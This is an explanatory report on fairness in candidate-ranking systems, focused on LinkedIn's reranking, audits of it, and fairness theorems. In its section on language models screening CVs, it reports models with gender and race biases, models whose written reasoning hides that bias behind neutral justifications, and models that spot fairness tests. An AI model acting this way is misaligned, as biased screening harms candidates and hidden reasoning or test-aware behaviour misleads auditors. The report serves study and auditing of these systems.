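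Similar outcomes across groups are also weak evidence that a test works, since even a lottery would meet the four-fifths rule. US guidelines only require an employer to show that a test predicts job performance if its results are unequal, so a vendor that removes the inequality also removes a legal reason to check. A test could rank men accurately and women almost at random and still pass equal shares of both. LinkedIn's accuracy tests are meant to catch this kind of fault.

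### An audit of pymetrics

pymetrics (2023) is one of the vendors that promise to "proactively debias" every algorithm, and it let outsiders check. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, examined its source code in summer 2020. The company has 50 to 100 of a client's best employees play twelve psychological games, and trains a model to tell their play from that of a comparison group. It then tries the model on more than 10,000 past players who gave their gender and ethnicity, selected so that each group is equally large. If the four-fifths rule fails, it retrains. If no model is both accurate and compliant, it deploys none.

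The auditors confirmed that the code did this and that no model used demographic data as an input. They also posed as a dishonest client and fed in manipulated employee data, but could not get a biased model past the checks. The software did not stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model, but the auditors judged the safeguard against this, a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague, to be adequate.

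The result is credible for the question it answered, but pymetrics helped set that question. It funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, paid before the findings, and four of its staff are co-authors of the paper. The two sides agreed beforehand not to dispute the four-fifths rule, and the auditors did not examine whether the games predict job performance. They also did not test combinations of race and gender, which can leave disparities undetected. Suppose 100 people from each group take a test, and 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 34 Black women pass. Women pass at 84% of the men's rate, and Black applicants at 84% of the white rate, so both comparisons satisfy the four-fifths rule even though Black women pass at only 68% of the white men's rate. According to the paper, pymetrics was interested in testing such combinations but feared legal trouble if it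 chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators don't recognise.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the exercise as an example of accountability done well, but Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* is less optimistic about audits. It looks at early audits and the incentives behind them, concludes that auditing alone will not produce accountability, and calls for regulators to set and enforce standards.

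### How company language changed after 2024

In January 2025 Meta told its staff that it was ending its main diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. According to the memo, which Axios published in *Read* (2025), Meta would drop its "Diverse Slate Approach", a practice of making sure that the candidates considered for a job come from varied backgrounds. It would also stop seeking out suppliers with diverse owners, disband its diversity team, and replace equity and inclusion training with programmes on "fair and consistent practices that mitigate bias for all". It had already ended its representation goals for women and ethnic minorities. Meta gave changes in US law and policy as the reason, and added that some people now understood "DEI" as preferential treatment.

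The memo uses the language of equal treatment. It states that nobody should gain or lose opportunities because of a protected characteristic. If Meta applied that principle to a candidate search, it would rule out moving women up the list to match their share of the pool. Requiring a diverse slate has roughly the same effect as that reordering, but through company policy instead of software. However, the memo concerns Meta's own employees and suppliers. It does not cover ranking models, the three levels of the 2021 framework, or the system Meta uses to adjust who sees job ads.

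Meta had already made changes closer to its products. It moved its Responsible AI organisation, which had developed the 2021 framework, into a team called Social Impact (Meta, 2022). In 2023 it broke the group up and sent some members to its AI infrastructure team, according to TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development*. A spokesman, Jon Carvill, said that Meta would keep investing in responsible AI. Losing a dedicated team threatens fairness testing more directly than a change in recruitment policy does, though it doesn't prove that the testing stopped.

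In February 2025 Google dropped some of its diversity hiring targets, according to Liedtke's *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (2025). In its note to employees, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Ends Diversity Goals for Its Workforce in Trump Era* (2025), it used the phrase "equal opportunities" instead. Within weeks it also replaced phrases such as "marginalised communities" and "underrepresented groups" on its Responsible AI team's web page with more neutral ones, according to Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus*. This edit is more relevant to products than the hiring targets are, because the team works on AI, but it only changes wording. It would matter for users if engineers also stopped comparing error rates between groups.

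The shift was not uniform. Microsoft's 2022 Standard refers repeatedly to "marginalized groups", a term close to the one Google removed. The company's public page, *Principles and approach*, promises more broadly that AI systems "should treat all people fairly", and an earlier copy of the page has the same sentence. LinkedIn's engineers were still writing about measures of equity in 2026.

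## Does equal treatment mean ignoring gender and race, or being equally accurate about everyone?

Companies that promise equal treatment can mean either of two things, and a ranking model can satisfy one while failing the other.

Blindness means that a candidate's group makes no difference to the score. If someone changes the name on a profile from Anna to Adam and leaves everything else alone, the score must stay the same:

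score( profile, woman ) = score( profile, man )

Equal accuracy means that a score has the same meaning for every group, which predictive parity measures. Engineers can edit profiles to quickly test whether a system ignores gender and race, but they need data on real outcomes to test equal accuracy.

Ignoring gender and being equally accurate for women and men conflict when the same fact predicts different things for each group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same profile, including a two-year gap in their work history, and 20 of the men and 30 of the women reply favourably to a recruiter. A model that ignores gender must give all 200 the same score. The most accurate single score is 0.25, which is too high for the men and too low for the women. A model that uses gender can give the men 0.20 and the women 0.30, but then changing only the gender on a woman's profile lowers her score.

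Using gender to correct scores looks like the opposite of treating everyone the same, which Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues call an "apparent paradox". They resolve it by saying that LinkedIn treats people equally when its scores correspond equally well to real outcomes in every group. They still use gender only as a last resort, as they did for People Also Viewed.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a good reason for being equally accurate about everyone. A recruiter who knows that a score of 0.25 means a 20% chance for a man and a 30% chance for a woman has an incentive to treat men and women with the same score differently. Scores that are accurate for both groups remove that incentive.

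A man whose score falls from 0.25 to 0.20 may object that it fell because of how other men behaved. It did, but his gender-blind score also depended on other people's behaviour, since it was based on everyone with a gap in their work history. Ignoring gender limits which averages a model may use, but doesn't give anyone an individual assessment. If the profile captures everything relevant, so that a man and a woman with the same profile have the same chance, ignoring gender no longer conflicts with being equally accurate. It therefore makes sense to look for missing information before using gender.

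### Accurate scores can still miss more qualified women

Equal accuracy also has a drawback. Suppose 1,000 men and 600 women match a search, and a model scores each person's likelihood of being qualified as either 0.8 or 0.2. The scores are correct for both groups. The recruiter picks everyone who scored 0.8.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 1,000 | 600 |
| Score 0.8, picked | 500 | 100 |
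| Qualified among those picked | 400 | 80 |
| Score 0.2, not picked | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified among those not picked | 100 | 100 |
| Share of qualified people picked | 80% | 44% |
| Share of unqualified people picked | 20% | 5% |

The model satisfies predictive parity because, in both groups, 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers are qualified. Yet a qualified man has an 80% chance of being picked and a qualified woman only 44%. Half of the men are qualified but only 30% of the women, and most of the qualified women are among the low scorers, where they get the same scores as unqualified candidates.

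The recruiter could close the gap by picking 80% of the qualified women, which means finding 64 more of them. Only one in five low-scoring women is qualified, so the recruiter would have to pick 320 low-scoring women to find those 64. Only 34% of the 420 women picked would then be qualified, compared with 80% of the men. The other way to close the gap is to drop 222 of the high-scoring men, about 178 of them qualified, but this would not help any women.

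Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are accurate within each group, so that 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 are qualified.
- Qualified people have the same average score in every group.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in every group.

The example meets only the condition on accuracy. Qualified men average 0.68 and qualified women 0.47, while unqualified men average 0.32 and unqualified women 0.23. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of qualified people.

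A short calculation shows why. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, a the average score of its qualified members and b the average score of its unqualified members. Accurate scores must average out to q across the whole group:

q × a + ( 1 − q ) × b = q, which rearranges to b = q × ( 1 − a + b )

If a and b are the same for women and men but q differs, the equation can hold for both groups only if b is 0 and a is 1, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three conditions can be approximately met only in cases close to one of the two exceptions, so allowing small deviations doesn't remove the conflict.

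Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a related result for yes-or-no decisions. Her subject was COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right, because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data went on to reoffend. In terms of hiring, her equation is:

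share of unqualified picked = q / ( 1 − q ) × ( 1 − v ) / v × share of qualified picked

Here v is the share of picked people who are qualified. In the example, the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for the men and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.05 for the women. If v is the same for both groups but q differs, at least one of the other two shares must also differ, unless no unqualified people are picked.

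Chouldechova uses "predictive parity" to mean that v is equal across groups, where v is calculated over everyone above a cut-off. LinkedIn instead compares people with the same score. The two versions give the same result in the example because it has only two scores, but they can differ when there are many. If the men above the cut-off mostly score 0.9 and the women mostly 0.6, a larger share of the women picked will be unqualified, even though the scores are accurate.

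Neither theorem shows which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. Ignoring gender does not avoid the conflict, since the results hold however a model computes its scores. By choosing predictive parity, LinkedIn accepts that its model may find a smaller share of the qualified women than of the qualified men when the groups differ.

### When the records are biased

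These results assume that someone knows who is qualified. Platforms instead record contacts, replies and hires, and these labels can be skewed against a group, a problem called label bias.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have similar profiles, and 400 people in each group can do the job. Past recruiters contacted half of the capable men, a quarter of the capable women and nobody else. The platform's records therefore show 200 contacts with men and 100 with women. A model that predicts contacts accurately scores the men 0.2 and the women 0.1. It satisfies predictive parity, although the women are as capable as the men.

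Engineers can't discover this from the records, however they measure accuracy, because the records contain only the product of two quantities:

share contacted = share capable × share of capable people contacted

Suppose recruiters contact only capable candidates, and they contact half of the capable men but only a quarter of the capable women. If 40% of the women are capable, recruiters contact 10% of all the women. They would also contact 10% if only 20% of the women were capable and recruiters contacted half of those, as they did with the men. In both cases the platform would hold the same scores, genders and contacts. Any accuracy check uses only those three columns, so it would give the same result in both cases. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. To tell the two cases apart, engineers need other evidence, such as a work test marked without names.

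A model that ignores gender does better here, because it would give everyone 0.15 and rank equally capable women and men together. A check for equal accuracy would flag it for overrating women, since recruiters contacted only 10% of them, and calibrating by gender would cut the women's scores to 0.1. The method that repaired People Also Viewed would in this case copy the recruiters' bias into the scores. But ignoring gender doesn't reliably prevent bias either, because a model that never receives gender can still learn to give lower scores for part-time work or membership of a women's network.

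Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. If members of a group rarely used LinkedIn or rarely appeared in results, the model has little data about them and may give even a highly qualified member a score near zero. They suggest reserving perhaps 5% of sessions for showing people who might be qualified but whom the model can't yet assess, and learning from the results. This supplies missing labels but doesn't correct biased ones, because if recruiters see capable women more often and still pass them over, the new records will contain the old preference. The researchers call the wider problem of groups being selected too rarely an open research question.

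### Swapping neighbours in a list

LinkedIn now runs the Listwise Outcome Test on rankings. The test comes from *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021), which adapts an idea the economist Gary Becker introduced in 1957. Becker's idea was that if an employer holds one group to a higher standard, the members of that group who meet it should turn out better than people hired from other groups.

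In a ranked list, the equivalent question is whether swapping neighbours would improve the order. A fair ranker in their sense cares only about putting the people with the best expected outcomes first. The gain from a swap is then:

gain = ( weight of higher place − weight of lower place ) × ( average outcome of lower person − average outcome of higher person )

Suppose the top place has a weight of 1 and the next 0.63, as in the NDCG measure. In searches with a woman in first place and a man in second, the women average an outcome of 0.25 and the men 0.30. Swapping them would raise the weighted outcome by (1 − 0.63) × (0.30 − 0.25), or about 0.02 per search. An unbiased ranker would leave no such gain, so the order must have favoured the women. Roth and colleagues proved that comparisons like this are all an auditor can test with only ranks, groups and outcomes. The auditor doesn't need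 to know what information the model had about each person.

They tried the test on InstaJobs, a since-retired LinkedIn program that notified members about vacancies. For about 193,000 jobs, they ranked the 11 people with the highest scores and compared each person with the one directly below. Where a woman ranked directly above a man, the man did better on average at all ten positions, and the difference was statistically significant at eight of them. Where a man ranked directly above a woman, the man also did better, as expected in a correct ranking. The program was therefore underrating men. The researchers confirmed this using the scores, since men had better outcomes than women with the same score. People Also Viewed had the reverse fault, which suggests that inaccurate scores don't always harm the same group.

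A small bias can escape the test. If a model takes 0.05 off every woman's score, it wrongly ranks a man with a true chance of 0.30 above a woman with 0.33. But if most men ranked directly above women have much better chances than those women, the average difference still looks right and the test misses these errors. Longer lists make the test more sensitive, because neighbours in a long list are usually closer in quality. People near the top also get more clicks because of their position, so auditors have to estimate that effect and remove it.

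The test also inherits label bias. Roth and colleagues used an outcome based on whether a member applied and whether the application received a recruiter's attention. If recruiters ignored good applications from women, the recorded outcomes would understate the quality of those applications, and the test would make it look as if the program ranked women too high. The InstaJobs result shows that the scores were wrong about the recorded outcome, but it can't show that the men were better candidates.

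### Swapping the name on a CV

Employers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read applications. Researchers often can't see later outcomes for these systems, so they mostly test whether the models ignore gender and race. They give a model the same CV under different names, a method economists have long used on human employers. In the largest recent experiment on employers, with more than 83,000 applications to US firms, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

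*Can LLMs Hire Fairly* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated that experiment with 14 language models and 6,007 real job adverts. Each model answered yes or no to whether to invite a candidate to a phone screen. To test for racial bias, each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names, and 1.92 points more often for men than for women. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names or men. Nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and ten of the twelve tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

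Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps once the task resembled real recruitment. The models showed almost no bias when given a simple prompt that told them not to discriminate. When the researchers added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mentioning membership of a historically Black college's alumni network could also trigger bias, so deleting names would not be enough to prevent it. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't reveal the bias.

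*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) tested 22 models by having them choose between two CVs, one under a woman's name and one under a man's. Rozado showed each pair twice with the names swapped, so a better CV couldn't explain the result. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,800 decisions across 70 professions, according to Kickresume's *Optimize your gender for ChatGPT*. The men's rate of 43.1% is 76% of the women's, which would fail the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold. Rozado found that women scored only negligibly higher when the models rated each CV alone.

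In Japan, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models gave female-named candidates higher scores than otherwise identical male-named ones. The average gap was 0.162 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the gap was significant for four of the five models.

Other researchers have found the opposite. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model estimated salaries between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for men, whether it acted as a regular recruiter or a senior expert. In one set of GPT-4o-mini results, the average difference was $899. Differences by race were less consistent.

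According to the Techstrong article *Are open source hiring bots biased toward men*, Sugat Chaturvedi and a colleague tested six mid-sized open models on 332,044 Indian job adverts. When asked to choose between equally qualified candidates, the models chose women for callbacks significantly less often than men, especially for better-paid jobs.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an older study, found the largest gap. It tested models that match CVs to job descriptions by text similarity. The models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time, according to the University of Washington, where the researchers worked. They never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

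*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports one of the most recent tests, which found almost no difference between groups. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 points. The test was limited to 12 basic profiles for each field. The researchers could rule out a penalty larger than about a twentieth of a place in rankings of job candidates, but they couldn't do so for lending or triage.

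### Why the audits disagree

The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suspected that the cause was the extra training developers use to remove bias. The shift that Gao and colleagues saw after 2023 fits this explanation, but they didn't test the training itself.

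A model's age can't fully explain its bias, because researchers have reached opposite results with the same model. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men, whereas Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men. Black men scored 0.30 points lower than White men. If an employer accepted everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of candidates, a Black man's chance would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a White man's, and a Black woman's would be 1.7 percentage points higher. An analysis that combined women and men would largely hide the penalty for Black men. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), by the same researchers, reports a preference for women in all five models they tested and a penalty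 for Black men in most of them.

An audit's result can also depend on which decision it tests. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether they would hire a candidate and what they would pay. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than an identical man, but most of them offered her less money. The overall pay gap was under three cents in the dollar. An audit of only one of these decisions would have missed a bias in the opposite direction.

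Researchers also signal gender and race in different ways. Keita and colleagues changed the candidate's description as well as the name. Their female candidate might be "understanding" and a "people manager", and the male one "technical" and a "technical lead". In a smaller test on 300 CVs, they gave both candidates the same descriptions and varied only the name, title and pronouns. Men still got higher estimates from three of four models acting as regular recruiters, but from only one of four acting as senior experts. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the full gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which a recruiter might regard as real information.

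Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to test different signals for the same group. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026), changing the signal could change both the size and direction of the bias they measured.

Side-by-side comparisons add further distortions. Most of the models Rozado tested tended to choose whichever candidate came first. Vohra and Ravikiran measured an advantage of 0.11 places for the first name in a list of four, at least as large as any effect of race or gender in their rankings. They also found that when applications were identical except for names, models ranked all the candidates equal and, in 89% of cases, could identify the request without prompting as a likely test of bias or fairness. The models also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so a tie in such a test is weak evidence of fairness.

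An average gap of zero can hide bias too. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million CV summaries for recruiters. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly in the extreme cases. In a simulated hiring round, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently harming one group, a pattern that a standard audit could miss.

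These differences make it unsafe to assume that language models in general favour women or men. The more recent audits of yes-or-no decisions and ratings mostly show small gaps or a preference for women and Black candidates, while salary estimates still tend to favour men. None of these researchers tested the ranking systems that LinkedIn or Meta run.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to make the model itself blind to race and gender. They located the patterns of internal activity that differ between Black and White candidates, and between women and men, and moved each to the midpoint between the two groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one, with little loss of general ability. The method fits a strict reading of equal treatment, but it would also remove the information LinkedIn used to correct its scores for women. An employer would need to find out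 which candidates could do the job to learn whether the method makes scores more or less accurate for each group.

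## How can a candidate ranking make up for past barriers?

Making a model blind to gender, or equally accurate for women and men, changes its scores but does not guarantee that a recruiter will see many women, because most of the high scores may still belong to men even when the scores are right. A platform that wants a different mix can keep the same scores and change the order of the list, which candidates enter it, or how the page presents them.

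### Reordering a list by hand

LinkedIn Recruiter reorders candidates using a method called representative ranking. Geyik and colleagues published the algorithm, which is simple enough to work through on paper. Its inputs are each candidate's score and gender, plus a target share for each gender. LinkedIn sets the targets to match the candidate pool, so the search that returns 80 men and 20 women has a target of 20% women.

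The target sets a minimum and a maximum for each group at every length of list:

minimum in the first k places = target share × k, rounded down

maximum in the first k places = target share × k, rounded up

With a 20% target for women, the first four places can have no women, but the first five must have exactly one and the first ten exactly two. The ranking has to meet a minimum and a maximum at every place because a recruiter may stop reading anywhere.

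The version LinkedIn uses, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top down and applies two rules at each place:

- If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining member.
- Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining person from any group that is still below its maximum.

Suppose the twelve highest-scoring candidates are ten men, who score 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82, and two women, who score 0.87 and 0.80. Ranked by score alone, the women come sixth and twelfth.

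With the 20% target, the four highest-scoring men take the first four places. At the fifth place, the minimum number of women rises to one, so the woman with 0.87 goes there, ahead of the man with 0.88. Men fill the next four places. At the tenth place, the minimum rises to two, so the woman with 0.80 moves ahead of the men with 0.83 and 0.82. In total, three men drop one place each.

With a target of 50%, the minimum number of women rises by one at every second place, so the same two women come second and fourth. The sixth, eighth and tenth places then go to women who score below 0.80.

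The maximum can also place women lower than their scores would. If the two highest-scoring candidates were women, a 20% target would let one rank first, but the other could rank no higher than sixth because the maximum allows only one woman in the first five. Geyik and colleagues consider the minimum more important, but keep the maximum because extra places for one group leave fewer for the others. A method meant only to offset women's disadvantages would not need a maximum.

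Behzad and colleagues say the system never compares men's scores with women's, but the published algorithm does compare them at any position in the ranking where both groups are within their limits.

### Measuring the gap with skew

Skew measures how far a list is from its target:

skew of a group in the first k places = ln ( its share of those places / its target share )

In the ranking by score, one of the first ten people is a woman. Women hold 10% of these places against a target of 20%, so their skew is ln(0.1 / 0.2), or −0.69. The men's skew is ln(0.9 / 0.8), or 0.12. The lower skew, called MinSkew, measures how underrepresented the worst-placed group is. After reordering, both skews are zero. The first five places in the ranking by score contain no women, and since the logarithm of zero is undefined, engineers have to adjust the calculation there.

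Zero skew means only that the list matches the chosen target. The reordered list, with two women among ten candidates, has a skew of −0.92 against a 50% target.

Skew covers one group at one cut-off, so Geyik and colleagues also use a measure that combines all groups and all list lengths, giving the top places the most weight. But with a 50% target, this measure has the same value whether women or men are short by a given amount, so it doesn't show which group is underrepresented.

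### The target carries the moral choice

The target determines how much the algorithm compensates for past barriers. The table shows where the two women rank under three targets, assuming for illustration that women are 40% of the platform's members.

| Target taken from | Women's share | Woman with 0.87 | Woman with 0.80 | Higher-scoring men below the woman with 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (order by score) | – | 6th | 12th | 0 |
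| The candidate pool | 20% | 5th | 10th | 2 |
| All members | 40% | 3rd | 5th | 7 |
| An even split | 50% | 2nd | 4th | 8 |

A target based on women's share of the candidate pool corrects only for barriers that affect how candidates in the pool are ranked. If past exclusion has lowered women's scores, for instance because they got fewer promotions, reordering the candidates offsets that effect. If it has kept women out of the occupation, so that the pool is only 20% female, the target is also 20% and the ranking doesn't make up for the exclusion. Targets based on women's share of all members, or on an even split, also address this exclusion, but they put more women above men with higher scores. They also assume that without past barriers, women's share of the occupation would equal their share of members or be half, which may be true of some occupations and not of others.

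These targets are easy to confuse. MIT Technology Review (2021) corrected an article about LinkedIn to clarify that the company's AI aims for a representative mix of genders, not an even one.

LinkedIn's researchers called the pool target equal opportunity in 2019 and equity in 2023. Which label fits depends on what the scores measure, although DetGreedy produces the same list either way. If the scores mostly reflect recruiters' old habits, the 2019 assumption that everyone who matches a search is qualified is reasonable, and reordering removes a distortion. If a candidate who scores 0.95 really is a better prospect than one who scores 0.80, reordering moves weaker prospects up because of their gender, which is why the 2023 researchers count it as equity.

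Geyik and colleagues say that ethical, social and legal considerations should guide the choice of target. They justify LinkedIn's choice partly on practical grounds. Customers wanted help finding diverse candidates, and a recruiter who has seen a report on the gender mix of an occupation will see the same mix at the top of the search results. LinkedIn launched such reports alongside the reordering, according to *LinkedIn launches gender diversity insights in products* (2018) in the trade magazine Recruiter. It also planned to show employers how their job adverts and messages performed with women and men.

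### The 2018 test

LinkedIn tested the method on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users over three weeks in 2018. A random half saw reordered results and the rest saw candidates in order of score. Geyik and colleagues counted a list as representative if no gender fell below its minimum at any point in the ranking. Lists were representative in 33% of searches without reordering and 95% with it. Average MinSkew in the first 100 places improved from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the most underrepresented gender went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%.

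That conversion assumes natural logarithms, as the paper's definition specifies. But the paper's worked example gives the logarithm of 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 value. If LinkedIn's engineers also calculated the averages in base 10, the worst-placed gender started at only 55% of its target.

The rise to 95% is unsurprising because the algorithm enforces the rule that the measure checks. The 33% also makes the old lists look worse than they were, because a list can fail the check by a single place, as the order by score in the example does when it puts the woman with 0.87 one place too low.

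The numbers of messages recruiters sent and candidates accepted both stayed within about 1% of their earlier levels, with no statistically significant change. The example suggests this is because scores near the top of a large pool are close together, so swapping neighbours barely lowers the expected number of successes. If the scores are accurate chances of success, the first ten people in order of score would yield 8.82 successes on average, and the first ten under the 20% target would yield 8.79. A 50% target makes a larger difference even in the first five places, where expected successes fall from 4.57 to 4.46, and the loss grows as the list goes deeper into the smaller group.

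The test reported total messages only, so it doesn't show whether women received more of them. Whether reordering affects hiring is a separate question.

### Why LinkedIn corrects the list and not the model

Geyik and colleagues preferred to correct LinkedIn's results rather than change the training data or the model, because the same step works with any model and can run last, after business rules have removed some candidates. They found this easier in practice than removing bias from the data, where other details of a profile can reveal a person's gender.

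Their system reorders candidates at two stages, first when one model cuts the matches down to a shorter list and again when a second model ranks the people who remain. Reordering only at the end could not bring back women whom the first model had dropped. The system sets the target by counting the women and men among all the matches, and in 2018 it relied on inferred gender. The researchers noted that if a system used members' own answers, members could have a reason to misstate their gender because it affects their rank.

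DetGreedy always meets the minimums when there are two or three groups, but it can fail with four or more. Suppose the targets for four groups are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two highest scorers, one from each small group, take the first two places. Both large groups are then due their first member at the third place, which only one of them can fill.

This matters to a platform that wants to cover combinations such as gender and age, since three gender categories and three age bands make nine groups. Geyik and colleagues wrote variants that check which group will need a place soonest, and a sorting method that they proved always meets the minimums. They compared the algorithms on a million simulated rankings for each number of groups from two to ten. DetGreedy broke the minimums more often as the number of groups grew, but its lists stayed closest to a ranking by score. LinkedIn chose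 it for gender, where it doesn't break the minimums.

### What outsiders found

Without LinkedIn's permission or help, Behzad and colleagues tested whether the live system still behaves this way. They used Recruiter Lite, a restricted version that costs $170 a month, and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches in the New York area between December 2024 and May 2025. Forty searches were plain job titles. For the other 38, they used a language model to turn real job adverts into search terms, and narrowed each search to at most about 1,000 matches so they could see the whole list and calculate women's true share of it.

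The auditors also measured the shortage of women on the first page as skew. Across the searches with usable data, average MinSkew was −0.360 in the first 25 places and −0.213 in the first 100. The most underrepresented gender therefore had about 70% of its expected share on the first page and 81% over four pages. Both skew values are significantly worse than the −0.011 that LinkedIn reported in 2019.

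Chance explains part of this. When the auditors shuffled the candidates at random, women's average skew in the first 25 places was −0.105 and men's was −0.064, a difference of 0.04. In the real lists the difference was 0.18 for searches based on job adverts and 0.27 for plain job titles, so the tilt towards men is larger than shuffling produces. LinkedIn's DetGreedy algorithm should also bring a list closer to its target than shuffling does, but women's share in the real lists was further away.

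One possible reason is that LinkedIn has changed the method. Another is that it sets its targets using the more distant members whose details Recruiter Lite hides and whom the auditors left out. The gender data may also differ, because the auditors guessed gender from first names while LinkedIn uses its own data. The auditors' guesses matched a manual check of 5,700 profiles 95% of the time.

Behzad and colleagues think LinkedIn probably still applies some correction for gender, because the gaps shrink towards zero further down the list. This is weak evidence because six of the eight searches with the most complete data had fewer than 200 matches, and the first 100 people in a pool of 130 will resemble the pool whatever their order. Skew also jumps suddenly at places 25, 50 and 75, where Recruiter's pages end, which is a more specific sign that some adjustment happens page by page.

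Unlike the 2018 test, the audit also measured turnover. For each group, this was the share of people in the top places on one day who were no longer there on a later day. In the searches based on job adverts, 45% of the women on the first page were gone a day later, compared with 38% of the men. In the searches for plain job titles, 81% of the women and 73% of the men were gone after four days. After adjusting for the number of days elapsed, women's turnover was about seven percentage points higher than men's in the first 25 places and four points higher in the first 50. There was no significant difference in the first 75 or 100.

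DetGreedy can't prevent this, since its minimum guarantees places for women but not for the same women. The auditors couldn't tell whether people disappeared from the list because someone hired them or because the system reordered it, and the size of the group didn't explain the difference.

The results for race are much less certain. The race labels agreed with human annotators only 72% of the time, even after the auditors reduced them to two groups, White and other, and the results showed no consistent pattern. The auditors also tried to test the system with invented profiles, but LinkedIn's spam and identity checks interfered. They want LinkedIn to offer researchers test accounts that never appear in real searches.

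### Changing who enters the pool

A recruiter can also find more women by widening the search. LinkedIn's diversity nudges, announced on 10 August 2022 according to HR Dive, suggest this when either gender makes up less than 45% of the results. In a demonstration for HR Brew, adding one location to a search for software engineers raised the share of women from 20% to 35%.

Nudges and reordering reinforce each other. Suppose the second location adds 50 men and 50 women to the 80/20 pool. The pool now has 130 men and 70 women, so the pool target rises from 20% to 35% women, and a first page of 20 has seven women instead of four. But each person's chance of getting onto that page falls from one in five to one in ten, for women and men alike. The nudge helps women as a group, but the 20 women already in the pool face more competition.

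Wider search terms may also correct a fault in the search. Jennifer Shappley of LinkedIn told Fortune (2022) that women tend to list soft skills on their profiles and men technical ones. If so, a search for technical keywords misses women who could do the job. The suggested terms need checking, though. In the same demonstration, the tool proposed adding real estate and hospitality to the search for software engineers, and LinkedIn's head of product admitted that some of the skills might not apply to every such job.

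It is unclear whether LinkedIn still shows nudges. Behzad and colleagues never saw one, although women made up well below 45% of some of their pools. LinkedIn may have dropped the feature or offer it only in the full version of Recruiter.

### Changing what the page shows

In 2023, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues at LinkedIn listed two further measures. They described one as an existing feature that lets recruiters hide candidates' names and photos. It is the purest form of equal treatment among these measures, since it gives no group an advantage and removes a cue that could prejudice the recruiter. However, it does not change who reaches the first page, and other details of a profile can still reveal a person's gender. It is unclear whether LinkedIn still offers the feature.

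The other measure, which they gave only as an example of what a product could do, reserves part of the screen for the highest-ranked members of an underrepresented group. They consider this a product decision because the model still ranks by the same scores. The result can be identical to reordering. For example, if two places on a page of ten are reserved for women, the women with scores of 0.87 and 0.80 get them, and the eight highest-scoring men fill the rest. Reordering to meet a 20% target puts the same ten people on the page.

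Recruiters can see that the platform has reserved a space and decide how much attention to pay to it, whereas a reordered list doesn't show who has moved. This visibility could also make recruiters take the candidates in that space less seriously.

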